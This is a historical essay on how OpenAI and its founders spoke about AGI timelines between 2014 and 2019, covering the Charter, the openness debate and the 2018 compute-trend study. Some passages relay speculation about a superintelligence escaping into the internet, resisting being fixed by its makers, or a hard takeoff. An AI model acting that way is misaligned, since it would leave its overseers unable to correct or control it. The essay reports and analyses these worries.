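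Musk and Altman then exchanged versions of that opening. Both versions warned applicants that the pay was low compared with what others would offer, but the published text said instead that the work is difficult. Neither version mentioned danger or dates. Nobody in the emails asks for gentler language about extinction, so the emails don't explain why the announcement was so much milder than Altman's essay. The announcement was meant to recruit researchers, many of whom found talk of superintelligence silly, so it would probably have been mild even if nobody had asked.

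### A billion dollars, to be spent slowly

OpenAI announced that its funders had committed $1 billion and that it expected to spend "only a tiny fraction" of this in the next few years. AFP and the BBC both reported that caveat. At first sight, it is better evidence about timelines than the sentence on prediction, because people who expect human-level AI within five years have little use for money they plan to spend in ten.

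A founder who thought there was a 20 percent chance of human-level AI within five years could still sensibly plan to hold back most of the money, because there was an 80 percent chance he would need it later. The plan is therefore evidence only against the founders having been confident of a very early arrival, and there is no sign that any of them were. In a retrospective that OpenAI published ten years after the launch, the writer recalled a conviction that the work was worth doing "even with a small chance of success".

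OpenAI lacked people at the beginning, and the founders may also have had no idea how to spend a billion dollars quickly. Even with the staff of 60 it later had, at $300,000 a year each, the laboratory would have spent $18 million annually and the pledge would have lasted more than 50 years.

The size of the pledge was partly for show. In its published reply to Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) said that Brockman and Altman had first planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them to announce a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" and promised to cover whatever other donors did not. By OpenAI's count, the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, or roughly $135 million in total, which is close to the original plan. OpenAI had an interest in making Musk's share look small, but if it raised only that much, it could not have spent a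 large part of a billion dollars, whatever it believed about timelines.

OpenAI changed its view of what AGI would cost before it changed its public position on timing. In early 2017, according to the same account, the founders realised that AGI would take vast amounts of computing power. They began to calculate how much, and concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year. At $2 billion a year, the whole 2015 pledge would have lasted six months. The slow spending plan therefore mainly reflects the founders' 2015 estimate of the cost, which was far too low. In the Charter, OpenAI wrote that it expected to need "substantial resources", but it still gave no date for AGI.

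### When "safely" disappeared

OpenAI's sentence about sharing AI exists in two versions, one ending "as is possible safely" and the other, on its page by June 2026, ending "as possible". The longer wording is certainly the original. Conn and Durusau reprinted it on December 11, 2015, and AFP, MIT Technology Review and the BBC quoted it the next day. Future Timeline's *OpenAI* (2015) included the same words on December 16, though a blogger may have copied them from an earlier report rather than from OpenAI's page.

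The shorter wording appears as early as December 17, 2015, when Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* quoted OpenAI as wanting AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". OpenAI may have changed its page within a week, or the quotation may be loose, since the post joins pieces of two sentences with an ellipsis. Loose quotation happens easily. For example, Wikipedia's version from about late 2018 gives the shorter wording but cites a BBC article that printed the longer one. Only a dated copy of OpenAI's own page could settle the question, and the dated full copies leave a gap of more than ten years, from the night of the launch to June 2026.

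OpenAI has given no public reason for dropping "safely", and there is none in the copies of the page. An editor might have wanted to tidy the awkward phrase "as is possible safely". OpenAI also changed the Twitter handle from @open_ai to @OpenAI and removed the email address at the end, and these changes look like housekeeping.

In the original announcement, OpenAI promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish and to share any patents with the world, and "safely" was the only limit it placed on sharing. Musk and Altman had not included the word in the versions they exchanged on December 8, so someone added it in the last three days before the announcement. In a November 20 email that OpenAI has published, Altman had already planned a bylaw requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that could compromise "the safety of humanity". A reader who knows only today's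 page, which omits "safely", could reasonably conclude that the founders saw no risk in giving advanced AI to everyone. Critics accused them of that at the time, even though the original included the word.

The sentences on prediction and damage are the same in Conn's copy and on OpenAI's current page, so the edit has no bearing on timelines. The edit is also separate from OpenAI's rewording of the mission statement in its tax returns. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had changed that statement six times in nine years of filings, ending with a version that did not mention safety.

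### The technical goals of June 2016

Six months after the launch, Sutskever, Brockman, Altman and Musk signed a post called *OpenAI technical goals* (OpenAI, 2016). It laid out a research plan but gave no target dates for OpenAI's long-term goal or for the projects leading to it.

The founders first wanted a way to measure progress. They proposed to score a program, or "agent", on how well it could achieve what its user intended in a wide range of settings, including games, robotics and language tasks. A single agent would have to be able to attempt all of them. They then described three projects: getting an off-the-shelf robot to do basic housework, building an agent that could carry out complex tasks described in words and ask questions when the instructions were ambiguous, and training one agent to solve every game in the initial test.

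Nonprofit Quarterly (2016) misread the first of these projects, reporting that OpenAI was creating an "off-the-shelf" robot. OpenAI had used the phrase to mean that somebody else would manufacture the robot, while OpenAI hoped to supply the learning algorithm.

With a score like that, the founders could have forecast, for example, that one agent would do as well as an average person on half of the tasks by the end of 2018. They wrote only that they were just getting started and that the details might change.

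The closest the post comes to a timeline is the founders' remark that they would always be testing new ideas because "our current ideas will not be enough to achieve our long-term goal." This rules out reaching human-level AI just by running the methods of 2016 on more computers. It does not rule out an early date, since someone could have found the missing ideas soon afterward. The founders wrote that promising algorithms existed for answering questions and for translation, but not for holding a conversation, fully understanding a document or following complex instructions. OpenAI expected to need new "paradigms" for these. ChatGPT was holding conversations with the public by the end of 2022, but a reader in 2016 could not have worked out from the post whether this would take six years or thirty.

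Two lesser documents contain vaguer hints about AGI's arrival. In the mission statement in its tax return for 2016, OpenAI wrote that AI "will help shape the 21st century" (Willison, 2026, *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*). This is about AI in general, so modest advances such as better spam filters might be enough to make it true. On an undated "About" page, apparently older than the Charter, OpenAI called AGI "the most significant technology ever created by humans" and wrote that AI would have a huge impact in the short term and that the first AGIs would later have an even greater one. OpenAI thus expected AGI to come after other influential AI, but didn't say how long after. If the page is older than the Charter, OpenAI was using the term AGI in public before April 2018.

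### The Charter's two-year clause

OpenAI wrote in the Charter that "the timeline to AGI remains uncertain", the same public position it had held for more than two years. It also repeated the About page's expectation that AI would have a broad impact on society before AGI arrived.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI was more specific about danger than it had been in 2015. It worried that the last stage of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". A laboratory that stops to test its system may lose to one that does not, so even careful people have a reason to hurry. To reduce that pressure, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of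 success in the next two years".

That wording is the same in a January 2023 copy of OpenAI's Charter, in the version held by AGORA (a database of AI policy documents), and on OpenAI's website in August 2026. The introduction to the 2023 copy opens with "We're releasing a charter", which OpenAI later removed.

In this clause, OpenAI said what it would do if a certain estimate became reasonable. It did not say that the estimate was reasonable in 2018, or when it would be. The clause therefore does not predict when AGI will arrive, although its probability and number of years make it look like the most precise timeline statement in any of OpenAI's official documents. Someone who expected AGI in 2150 could have signed it as readily as someone who expected it in 2021.

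The condition is also quite demanding. The example requires a better-than-even chance that a rival project will build AGI within two years. If the project's chance of success is the same every year, that yearly chance must be more than about 29 percent. Someone who gives the project even odds of succeeding within ten years is assuming a yearly chance of about 7 percent, or 13 percent over two years. That person could believe AGI was coming fairly soon and still see no reason for OpenAI to stop competing.

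The example condition is harder to meet in a crowded race because it concerns the chances of a single project. If five careful laboratories each had an independent 30 percent chance of building AGI within two years, there would be an 83 percent chance that at least one would succeed. But no laboratory would have better-than-even odds, so the condition would not be met. This is close to the situation that originally worried OpenAI. OpenAI left itself room to act earlier, since it said only that the condition "might be" typical.

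OpenAI would also have to judge whether the rival was value-aligned and safety-conscious, and it set no test for either. It would be judging a competitor at the moment when it had the most to lose by giving up. If the leading project was reckless, OpenAI had promised nothing and would presumably keep competing, when the pressure to skip precautions was greatest.

The clause also fits awkwardly with OpenAI's founding announcement of 2015. It works only if people can recognise that AGI is probably less than two years away, and the announcement had stressed how badly people judge such things. Altman's list of failed predictions included Wilbur Wright's estimate that flight was fifty years away, which he made less than three years before he and his brother flew in December 1903. A rival who followed a rule like OpenAI's and asked Wilbur for his odds in 1901 would have gone on competing.

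OpenAI may have since moved away from the promise. According to Demystify's *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* (2026), Altman left it out of five new principles he published in April 2026. But OpenAI kept the Charter, including the clause, on its website for at least another four months.

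## Interviews and public remarks, 2014 to 2017

OpenAI's official documents gave no dates for AGI. Its founders sometimes spoke more freely about dates when journalists or audiences questioned them, and more freely still in email. The most alarming date made public in these years came from an email that Musk wrote thirteen months before OpenAI was founded and did not intend for publication.

### Musk's "10 years at most"

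Musk told a symposium at MIT in October 2014 that AI could be mankind's "biggest existential threat" and likened it to summoning a demon, as Kedmey (2014) reported in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*. The next month, a comment under his name appeared on Edge, a website where scientists and writers discuss ideas, below a piece featuring the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier. Musk wrote that progress in AI, excluding narrow AI, was "incredibly fast", and that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, had no idea how fast. He wrote, "The risk of something seriously dangerous happening is in the five year timeframe," and added, "10 years at most."

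Those two sentences have the same wording in Benson's *Elon Musk thinks robots could turn on us* (2014), SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI*, Business Insider's *ELON MUSK* and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years*. In the sentence about progress, however, SlashGear has "artificial general intelligence", while Business Insider and IBTimes UK have "artificial intelligence". Musk excluded narrow AI in the same sentence, so the meaning is about the same.

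Musk sent the comment in an email to Edge's publisher, John Brockman (not OpenAI's Greg Brockman). According to Benson, it was posted by accident and Brockman took it down, but a visitor had already saved a screenshot, which ended up on Reddit. The usual story, reported by Business Insider and by Reese in *Elon Musk Predicted Artificial Intelligence Would Be 'Seriously Dangerous' by 2019*, is that Musk posted the comment himself and quickly deleted it. IBTimes UK reported that Musk's spokespeople confirmed the words were his and that he had not intended them for publication. The remark is therefore probably a better guide to what he believed than a prepared speech would be.

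Musk set a clear time limit, with his five years ending in November 2019 and his ten in November 2024, but he was much less clear about what would happen. "Something seriously dangerous" could mean a machine that outwits humanity or a program that shuts down a power grid. He also gave no probability, so he may have meant that a disaster was likely within ten years, or only that the chance would no longer be negligible by then.

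At the end of the message, Musk gave some idea of the event he had in mind. He wrote that the leading companies believed they could control "digital superintelligences" and keep bad ones from escaping into the internet, but that this "remains to be seen". No superintelligence had escaped by November 2024. Musk was wrong if he expected one to escape by then, though he may have been right if he thought there was a 5 percent chance.

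Readers interpreted the vague event in Musk's comment as something more definite. Business Insider wrote in its headline that killer robots would be here within five years, omitting his outer limit of ten. On the forum LessWrong, the post *Musk on AGI Timeframes* treated the comment as evidence of when he expected AGI, and called his dates "rather quite soon compared to most".

In December 2015 Karpathy, by then at OpenAI, told the technology site SingularityHub that Musk "talks about scales of tens or hundreds of years". That is hard to reconcile with "10 years at most". Musk may have changed his mind, or he may have talked to his researchers about humanity's distant future in general, with AI as one part of it.

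An email from two months later suggests that Musk had not changed his mind much. On February 19, 2016, he told Sutskever, Brockman and Altman that the probability of "DeepMind creating a deep mind" was rising every year. He wrote that it might not pass 50 percent in two to three years but would likely pass 10 percent. OpenAI published the email in 2024. Musk did not define a "deep mind" or say whether he meant the total chance by early 2019 or the chance in any one year. If he meant the total, he thought DeepMind would most likely not have succeeded by then. If he meant the yearly chance, a steady 10 percent would add up to 65 percent over ten years.

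Musk also wrote that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them, which is a reason to discount his figure. He was trying to get OpenAI to hire the best people with "a high sense of urgency", and a frightening figure helped him make that case.

Sutskever disagreed with part of this the same day. Musk had written that working out "concepts" did not sound very hard, and Sutskever answered that concepts were only one of several unsolved problems. He said programs also had to learn without labelled examples, apply what they learned from one task to another, and keep learning for as long as they ran, and that they were doing "pretty badly" with language. He wrote that nobody could build AI yet "because we lack key ideas", and that computers might also be too slow. Sutskever had come from Google, which owned DeepMind, so he was not an outsider unaware of how fast the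 field was moving. Yet 17 months later he told Musk that AGI might come within about six to eight years.

Musk kept warning about AI in public. In April 2016 a New York Times journalist asked him to respond to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, who had called his fears "hysterical". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of court and company documents, includes Musk's draft reply. He called AI "arguably the most powerful of all technologies" and said that powerful technologies can do both good and harm. His example was a Microsoft chatbot that had recently turned "incredibly negative". The chatbot is weak evidence for an existential threat, but it does show that a large company can lose control of what its program says.

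In June 2017, Musk replied on Twitter to news of a survey that put AI outperforming humans at everything around 2060, writing that it was "probably closer to 2030 to 2040". That was 13 to 23 years away, at the short end of the "tens or hundreds of years" that Karpathy had reported. Musk was also much clearer than in his email to Edge, because this time he referred to a particular event and called the dates probable.

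On August 12, 2017, Elon Musk tweeted that AI posed "vastly more risk than North Korea", according to Fortune (2023). The day before, an OpenAI program had beaten the world's best players of the video game Dota 2 in one-on-one matches. In September he tweeted that competition between countries for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. That danger does not depend on AGI ever arriving, because governments could go to war if they wrongly believed that a rival was close to building it.

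### Karpathy's several decades

Speaking for himself in the SingularityHub interview, Karpathy said he saw no threat from AI over the next five to ten years, a period that covered all the time left in Musk's timeline. Beyond that, he thought the question was "when" rather than "if".

He spoke of several decades when discussing the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight. By 2015, neural networks had become good at recognising objects, which is one of the visual cortex's functions. If the rest of the cortex works in much the same way, researchers might reproduce its other abilities with similar methods. Altman had relied on the same idea of a uniform cortex when he wrote that AI might be one algorithm away.

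Karpathy had described the difficulty with this argument three years earlier, in his post about a photograph of President Obama with his toe on a scale. A program can label every object in the photograph without getting the joke, so success at object recognition may be weak evidence of how long the rest will take. "Several decades" is still a more useful answer than Altman's "at some point", because it implies that the event won't happen by 2025.

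Karpathy also gave a reason to care about a danger that might be distant and unlikely. He said, in effect, that the stakes are so high that even a 1 percent chance of disaster would be worth worrying about. About 7.3 billion people were alive in 2015, so a 1 percent chance of killing them all equals 73 million deaths on average, roughly the toll of the Second World War.

He used 1 percent as an illustration, not as his estimate, and the argument depends heavily on that number. At one chance in a million, the average falls to 7,300 deaths, and the money would be better spent on measles. The argument also depends on whether anyone can reduce the risk. If $10 million of research lowered the chance from 1 percent to 0.99 percent, it would save 730,000 lives on average, at about $14 each. The same $10 million would save nobody if researchers in 2015 knew too little about the eventual machines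 to lower the risk.

Karpathy's last point was that he thought an AI as intelligent as a chimpanzee would be as worrying as one at human level. Chimpanzees do not threaten humanity, so the worry makes sense only if the step from chimpanzee level to human level is short. In that case, a forecast of human-level AI in 2050 gives people the wrong deadline for safety measures, because they would want those measures to work before AI reached chimpanzee level. They also might not recognise when it had reached that level.

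### Altman on the end of the world

In June 2015, six months before OpenAI's launch, Mike Curtis interviewed Altman on stage at Airbnb's Open Air conference. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) quotes Business Insider's report of the event. Altman said AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", then joked, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies."

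Quoting only the first half of Altman's sentence makes him sound as if he was simply predicting doom, but treating the whole sentence as a joke ignores the warning about extinction in his February essay. "Probably most likely" suggests a chance above 50 percent, but it would be unwise to take that as his estimate, because he was playing to an audience and the doubled hedge sounds like someone talking quickly. He implied only that investors would have time to make some money before the world ended.

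In the same interview Altman said that if he were Barack Obama he would commit "maybe $100 billion" to AI safety research and development, and that he had recently invested in a company doing such research. Galef, writing for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, noted that $100 billion was four orders of magnitude more than the institute's own grant programme. It was also a hundred times the sum OpenAI announced that December, which suggests that Altman was not merely joking about the danger. But he was speaking hypothetically and did not have to explain how anyone would spend the money. At $500,000 a researcher each year, $100 billion would employ 20,000 people for ten years, and there were far fewer AI safety researchers than that to hire.

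On May 25, 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a Manhattan Project for AI.

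A month later he wrote that the mission would be "to create the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals, with safety as "a first-class requirement". Musk replied that he agreed on everything. Neither man mentioned a date, but anyone who hopes to build the first general AI must think it will be built while they are still working on it.

### The launch-day interview

The journalist Steven Levy interviewed Altman and Musk when OpenAI launched. Scott Alexander quoted parts of the interview in an essay on his blog, Slate Star Codex. Musk described two schools of thought, one favouring many AIs and the other a small number, and said that "probably many is good". Altman said he wanted AI that everyone could use freely and that made people better, rather than "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human".

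Levy then asked whether OpenAI's own work could surpass human intelligence. "I expect that it will," Altman answered, adding that it would be open source and usable by everyone instead of just Google.

This is a stronger statement than anything in the founding announcement, which did not claim that OpenAI would be the one to build human-level AI. Altman expected OpenAI to go beyond human level, even though Levy's question left him free to say that this was merely possible. That was a lot to expect of nine researchers and engineers, though he did not say when it would happen.

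He also promised that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone", though in private he had been planning exceptions. In his June email to Musk, he mentioned "an ongoing conversation" about which work to open-source, and in November he had proposed requiring the board's approval to release dangerous technology.

Levy asked whether OpenAI would be empowering Dr. Evil, the film villain. Musk said they had debated this quite a bit. Altman answered that most people are good and together keep the bad ones in check. He thought that if many people had AI, the many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor. He was much more afraid of a world in which Dr. Evil had the only powerful AI and nothing could counteract it.

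This works when defence is about as easy as attack. A thousand honest people with good locks and alarms can probably cope with one burglar. It works less well against a weapon like the engineered virus in Altman's February essay, because one attacker needs to succeed only once, while a thousand defenders may have to produce a vaccine within weeks.

### Alexander's objection

Alexander thought Altman and Levy were focusing on the wrong danger. He wrote that they discussed who would "use" an intelligence vastly greater than humanity's "as if it were a microwave". He was more worried that nobody would be able to use it at all. When Google Maps sends a driver towards a cliff, Google fixes it, but a machine more powerful than its makers may resist being fixed.

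Alexander asked readers to imagine a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is sure it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who does not bother. Dr. Amoral has less work to do, so he wins any fair race. Alexander had hoped that the race would be unfair, because the cleverest researchers would understand the danger and join Dr. Good. But if Dr. Good publishes everything he discovers, he loses that advantage, because Dr. Amoral can download the design and run it on a supercomputer while Dr. Good is still testing.

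This matters most in a hard takeoff. Alexander's example was an AI that is as clever as a cow on January 1 and by February 1 has proved the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, and begun building a ring around the sun. If AI improves slowly, people can study and fix each version before the next, and many groups will have AIs of similar strength. Nobody has time to distribute an AI that improves this much within a month, and people can learn little from testing the cow-level version because the superhuman one has many more ways to cause trouble.

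He expected a fast transition partly because of how intelligence evolved. He scored animals by the evolutionary work needed to produce them, with nematode worms at 1, cows at 90, chimpanzees at 99 and modern humans at 100. Almost all the differences in intelligence that people care about would fall within the last point. Once researchers had a few basic principles, human and superhuman AI might require little more than extra simulated neurons. By this reasoning, Karpathy's chimpanzee would be frightening because it is so close to a human.

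The numbers on the scale are based on intuition, since nobody has measured the evolutionary work. Alexander also pointed out that evolution took some twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears, but people needed only tens of thousands of years to get from spears to nuclear weapons. Most of that second step came from people with much the same brains accumulating knowledge and passing it on, not from an increase in intelligence. They also needed time for mines, factories and experiments. A machine might learn faster, but physical processes such as melting metal would still take time. A hard takeoff concerns how long the change takes once it begins, and it could begin in 2020 or in 2120, so the argument gives no date for AGI.

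Alexander argued that OpenAI's policy did little good even if takeoff was slow, though he did not claim to know that it would be fast. If AI improved gradually, governments could break up a monopoly or regulate a company that abused its power, as they had threatened to do with Microsoft. A company could overpower the US government only if its AI became strong enough before anyone noticed, which would be a fast takeoff. If such an AI were also easy to control, Dr. Evil really would be dangerous, and OpenAI should not be sending him its research.

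This is a good argument, but Alexander was too relaxed about the slow case. He accepted the prospect of Google taking over the world because he thought human extinction would be far worse. A company could gain a great deal of power over ten years without breaking a law or alarming a regulator, particularly if politicians came to depend on its products. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, wrote that many people were "justifiably afraid" of concentrating the power to create AGI and choose its values, and that safety researchers disagreed among themselves about openness.

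### Sutskever's reply

Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, sent Alexander's essay to Musk on January 2, 2016. He had seen Musk and others from OpenAI "extolling the virtues of open sourcing AI" in interviews, and he warned that their approach might increase the risk to the world. The sender's name comes from the record of the 2026 trial between Musk and Altman, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026). Hassabis had a commercial reason to dislike a rival that gave its work away, though this does not make the argument wrong.

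Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues, and Sutskever replied. He fairly summarised the objection that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware. He did not dispute either condition, but wrote that OpenAI should "start being less open" as the technology came nearer. He took OpenAI's name to mean that AI should benefit everyone once it existed, and thought it "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

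In the main text of its 2024 post about Musk, OpenAI stopped the quotation there. Sutskever went on to say in the same sentence that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI did include these words in the copies of the emails that it posted, as VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk* shows, but they change the impression considerably. Sutskever was defending openness as a way to hire people, while three weeks earlier Altman had presented it to Levy as a way to protect the world from a single all-powerful AI.

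His reply answers Alexander only if OpenAI can tell when it is getting close to AGI. With five years' warning, OpenAI could publish freely for three years and then stop. In Alexander's example, an AI goes from the intelligence of a cow in January to superintelligence in February, and by then Dr. Amoral would already have most of the science. OpenAI could not take back a paper once rivals had downloaded it. The founders had just called the timing hard to predict, but this plan relied on them to notice AGI approaching in time to stop publishing.

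Sutskever evidently thought in January 2016 that the moment had not come, which fits his email to Musk the following month about missing ideas. He said nothing more direct about timing in this exchange.

In March 2016 a fact checker for Wired asked Brockman whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Brockman drafted an answer and sent it to Musk to check. He wrote that this was the best approach in the short term, without saying how long that was, but that in the longer term it might be better "not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". Musk replied that it sounded good.

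### Bostrom on openness

Bostrom took up the debate in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, which he released as a technical report in 2016 and published in a journal in 2017. He noted that OpenAI had built openness into its "brand identity", but that Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu already presented their latest work at conferences and released some of their code. OpenAI was therefore making an already open field more open, and both the benefits Altman promised and the dangers Alexander feared were probably smaller than the two men had suggested.

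Openness about a laboratory's safety techniques and goals seemed good to Bostrom on almost any view, since outsiders could use the techniques and watch for problems. He thought sharing source code, scientific results and perhaps capabilities was riskier because it could make the race closer just before advanced AI arrives.

If the leading laboratory is two years ahead and needs one year to make its system safe, it can take the year and still finish first. But if publication has cut its lead to three months, taking that year would put it behind. Its managers may then skip the safety work, or do it properly and lose to a less careful rival. This can happen without a hard takeoff as long as the race is close, so Bostrom's version of the objection is harder to answer than Alexander's. OpenAI included much the same worry about a competitive race in its 2018 Charter.

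He also gave a less suspicious explanation for Sutskever's remark about recruitment. AI researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations, and the most capable young researchers have the most to gain. A laboratory that wants to hire them has good reason to let them publish, even if it doesn't care about the public. OpenAI offered lower pay than Google, and could hardly have recruited Google's researchers if it had also asked them to work in secret.

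Bostrom expected openness to do more good than harm in the short and medium term. He thought that whether it was good in the long term might depend on whose interests count. A woman of 70 might gain a great deal if AI helped to cure cancer in 15 years instead of 40. People born in 2200 would barely notice that delay, but they would lose everything if haste led to extinction.

He tentatively thought that a philanthropic funder would speed up progress more by sharing its research than by keeping it secret, at least for theoretical work. If he was right, each useful paper OpenAI published brought AGI closer, while OpenAI was telling the public that nobody could say how close AGI was.

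## The 2018 study of training compute and how its trend held up

In December 2017, Altman linked AI breakthroughs to computing power without giving figures. OpenAI published some five months later. Its blog post *AI and compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, reported that the computation, or "compute", used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. This was the easiest to check of everything OpenAI published about the pace of AI in these years, and several researchers checked it.

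Amodei and Hernandez thought that progress in AI comes from better algorithms, more data and more compute. They measured compute because it is the only one of the three that is easy to count.

### What Amodei and Hernandez counted

"AI and Compute" estimated training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a single model. It described this as likely to be the best guide to how powerful the best models were. The speed of the best chip or the size of the biggest data centre would be a worse guide, because a company can own a huge number of chips without knowing how to make them all work on one model.

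"AI and Compute" measured training in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for one day, which comes to 8.64 × 10^19 operations, or about 10^20. Like the kilowatt-hour, the unit multiplies a rate by a time, so a machine that runs at 24 petaflop/s for one hour also performs one petaflop/s-day. The paper's figures are estimates of the operations the chips actually performed, which are usually far fewer than the manufacturer's advertised maximum.

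The chart includes only results that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and had enough published detail to estimate that compute. It has 15 systems. The first is AlexNet, an image classifier that Sutskever helped build and that made deep learning popular in 2012. The last are AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained in 2017 to play board games.

These conditions leave a lot to judgment. The chart includes DQN, the Atari-playing program that impressed Altman in 2015, although by OpenAI's figures it used about 1/200 as much compute as AlexNet. The chart could not include a large model that a company kept secret.

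In an appendix, OpenAI listed important results that had needed little compute. One was *Attention Is All You Need*, the June 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design later used in text generators such as GPT-3. OpenAI estimated that training the paper's model took 0.089 petaflop/s-days. AlphaGo Zero used about 21,000 times as much in the same year, so the size of a training run is a poor guide to how much the result will matter.

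### Two ways to measure a training run

If a paper described its network in enough detail, Amodei and Hernandez counted the operations directly. AlexNet performs about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps to process one image. Each step is two operations, which doubles the number. Training also requires a backward pass, in which the program works out how to adjust the network, and this brings the total to three times the cost of the forward pass alone. AlexNet's makers ran through 1.2 million images 90 times:

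1.2 × 10^6 × 90 × 0.75 × 10^9 × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 operations

OpenAI printed a slightly lower answer, 4.7 × 10^17, presumably because it had rounded the inputs. That is 0.0054 petaflop/s-days.

The second method uses the hardware and the time. AlexNet's makers reported that training took five to six days on two graphics processors, each with a top speed of 0.00158 petaflop/s. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so Amodei and Hernandez assumed that these ran at 33 percent of top speed:

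2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 × 0.33 ≈ 0.0057 petaflop/s-days

OpenAI gave this as 0.0058, about 7 percent above the first estimate. The agreement is reassuring, because the two methods share almost no inputs. They agree less closely for Neural Architecture Search, a project that trained 12,800 networks to find a good design. The first method gives 22 petaflop/s-days and the second gives 31.

Amodei and Hernandez could count the training operations for most of the papers. For a significant minority, they knew only the hardware and the training time, so they estimated from those. They checked most of their estimates with the people who had built the systems, and aimed to be right within a factor of two or three.

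The least certain figure they explained was for Google's translation system. The hardware and training time gave about 2.4 petaflop/s-days, but Google's production version used 100 to 1,000 times more data and went through it once instead of ten times, so it should have needed 10 to 100 times as much compute. They multiplied by the geometric mean, √(10 × 100), or about 32, and got 79 petaflop/s-days. If the right multiplier was 10 or 100, their figure is off by about a factor of three.

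### From 300,000-fold to 3.4 months

OpenAI's headline claim was that training compute had grown more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. AlexNet won an image-recognition contest in September 2012, and DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero 61 months later, in October 2017. A 300,000-fold increase takes 18.2 doublings, or one every 3.35 months over that period. Amodei and Hernandez fitted a line to the whole chart instead of using only its two ends, and got a doubling time of 3.43 months.

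Compute that doubles every 3.4 months grows by a factor of 11 or 12 a year. OpenAI called this roughly a factor of 10, the rate Sutskever had assumed for hardware in his July 2017 email to Musk.

The uncertainty in the individual estimates hardly affects the doubling time, because the overall growth was so large. If Amodei and Hernandez had estimated AlexNet's compute three times too low and AlphaGo Zero's three times too high, the true growth would be about 33,000-fold and the doubling time 4.1 months. If they had made the opposite errors, the doubling time would be 2.9 months. The choice of systems could affect the result much more.

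OpenAI later changed the doubling time and the Moore's law comparison in its post's opening paragraph. AI Impacts, a research group, quoted the original in *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), published the day after the post. The original gave a doubling time of 3.5 months and compared it with an 18-month doubling under Moore's law, the old observation that chips improve at a steady exponential rate. At that rate, it said, compute would have grown only 12-fold. The current version gives a doubling time of 3.4 months, a two-year doubling under Moore's law and a 7-fold increase. The first change is trivial, since the caption that AI Impacts copied already gave 3.43 months. The second makes the contrast with ordinary chip progress look larger, although two years is the more usual figure for Moore's law. Both versions slightly overstate growth under Moore's law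 if the period ends with AlphaGo Zero. Doubling every two years for those 61 months gives just under a 6-fold increase.

Most of the growth came from using more chips, though chips also got faster. Between 2012 and 2014, most of the results on the chart used one to eight graphics processors, each rated at 1 to 2 trillion operations a second. Over the next two years, large projects used 10 to 100 processors, each rated at 5 to 10 trillion. After that, researchers found ways to split the work among far more chips. This made the trend hard to sustain, because ten times as many chips cost about ten times as much, while a faster chip costs roughly the same as the one it replaces.

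### What OpenAI concluded

Amodei and Hernandez wrote that it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term." They gave several reasons. Start-ups were designing chips for AI. Companies used most of their neural-network compute to run finished models, so they could move some of it to training. The largest training runs used hardware that had cost only single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware.

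"AI and Compute" said it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would end soon, which is a weaker claim than predicting that it would continue. Someone who gave the trend a 30 percent chance of lasting another year could agree, because being 70 percent sure that it would end is not confidence. The study also said the trend might last "several more years" if companies had enough economic incentive, but it did not estimate how likely that was.

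"AI and Compute" concluded that absolute limits "remain far away" because the world spent $1 trillion a year on computer hardware. At the measured growth rate, the limits were fairly near. If the largest run used $5 million of hardware, spending would have to grow 200,000-fold to reach $1 trillion. That takes 17.6 doublings, or five years at 3.4 months each. If chips became ten times cheaper every four years, it would take about six and a half years. By the mid-2020s, a single model would have needed as much hardware as the world bought in a year.

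"AI and Compute" acknowledged that more compute sometimes only exposes an algorithm's flaws, and that past trends could not show how long this one would last or "what will happen while it continues." It gave no date for AGI and did not use the term. Because capabilities might grow rapidly, it called for work on safety and misuse to start at once. It also said that, as long as the trend continued, it was worth preparing for systems "far outside today's capabilities," a phrase broad enough to cover both a good household robot and a superintelligence.

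In November 2019 four others at OpenAI, including Brockman and Sutskever, published an addendum that extended the data back to the perceptron, a simple neural network from 1959. They found that training compute had doubled about every two years until 2012, close to the pace of Moore's law. This growth had changed little during the "AI winters", when funding and enthusiasm collapsed. They trusted these older estimates only to within a factor of ten. They said they were very uncertain about the future but still thought it difficult to be confident that the rapid growth since 2012 would stop, though it had stalled by then.

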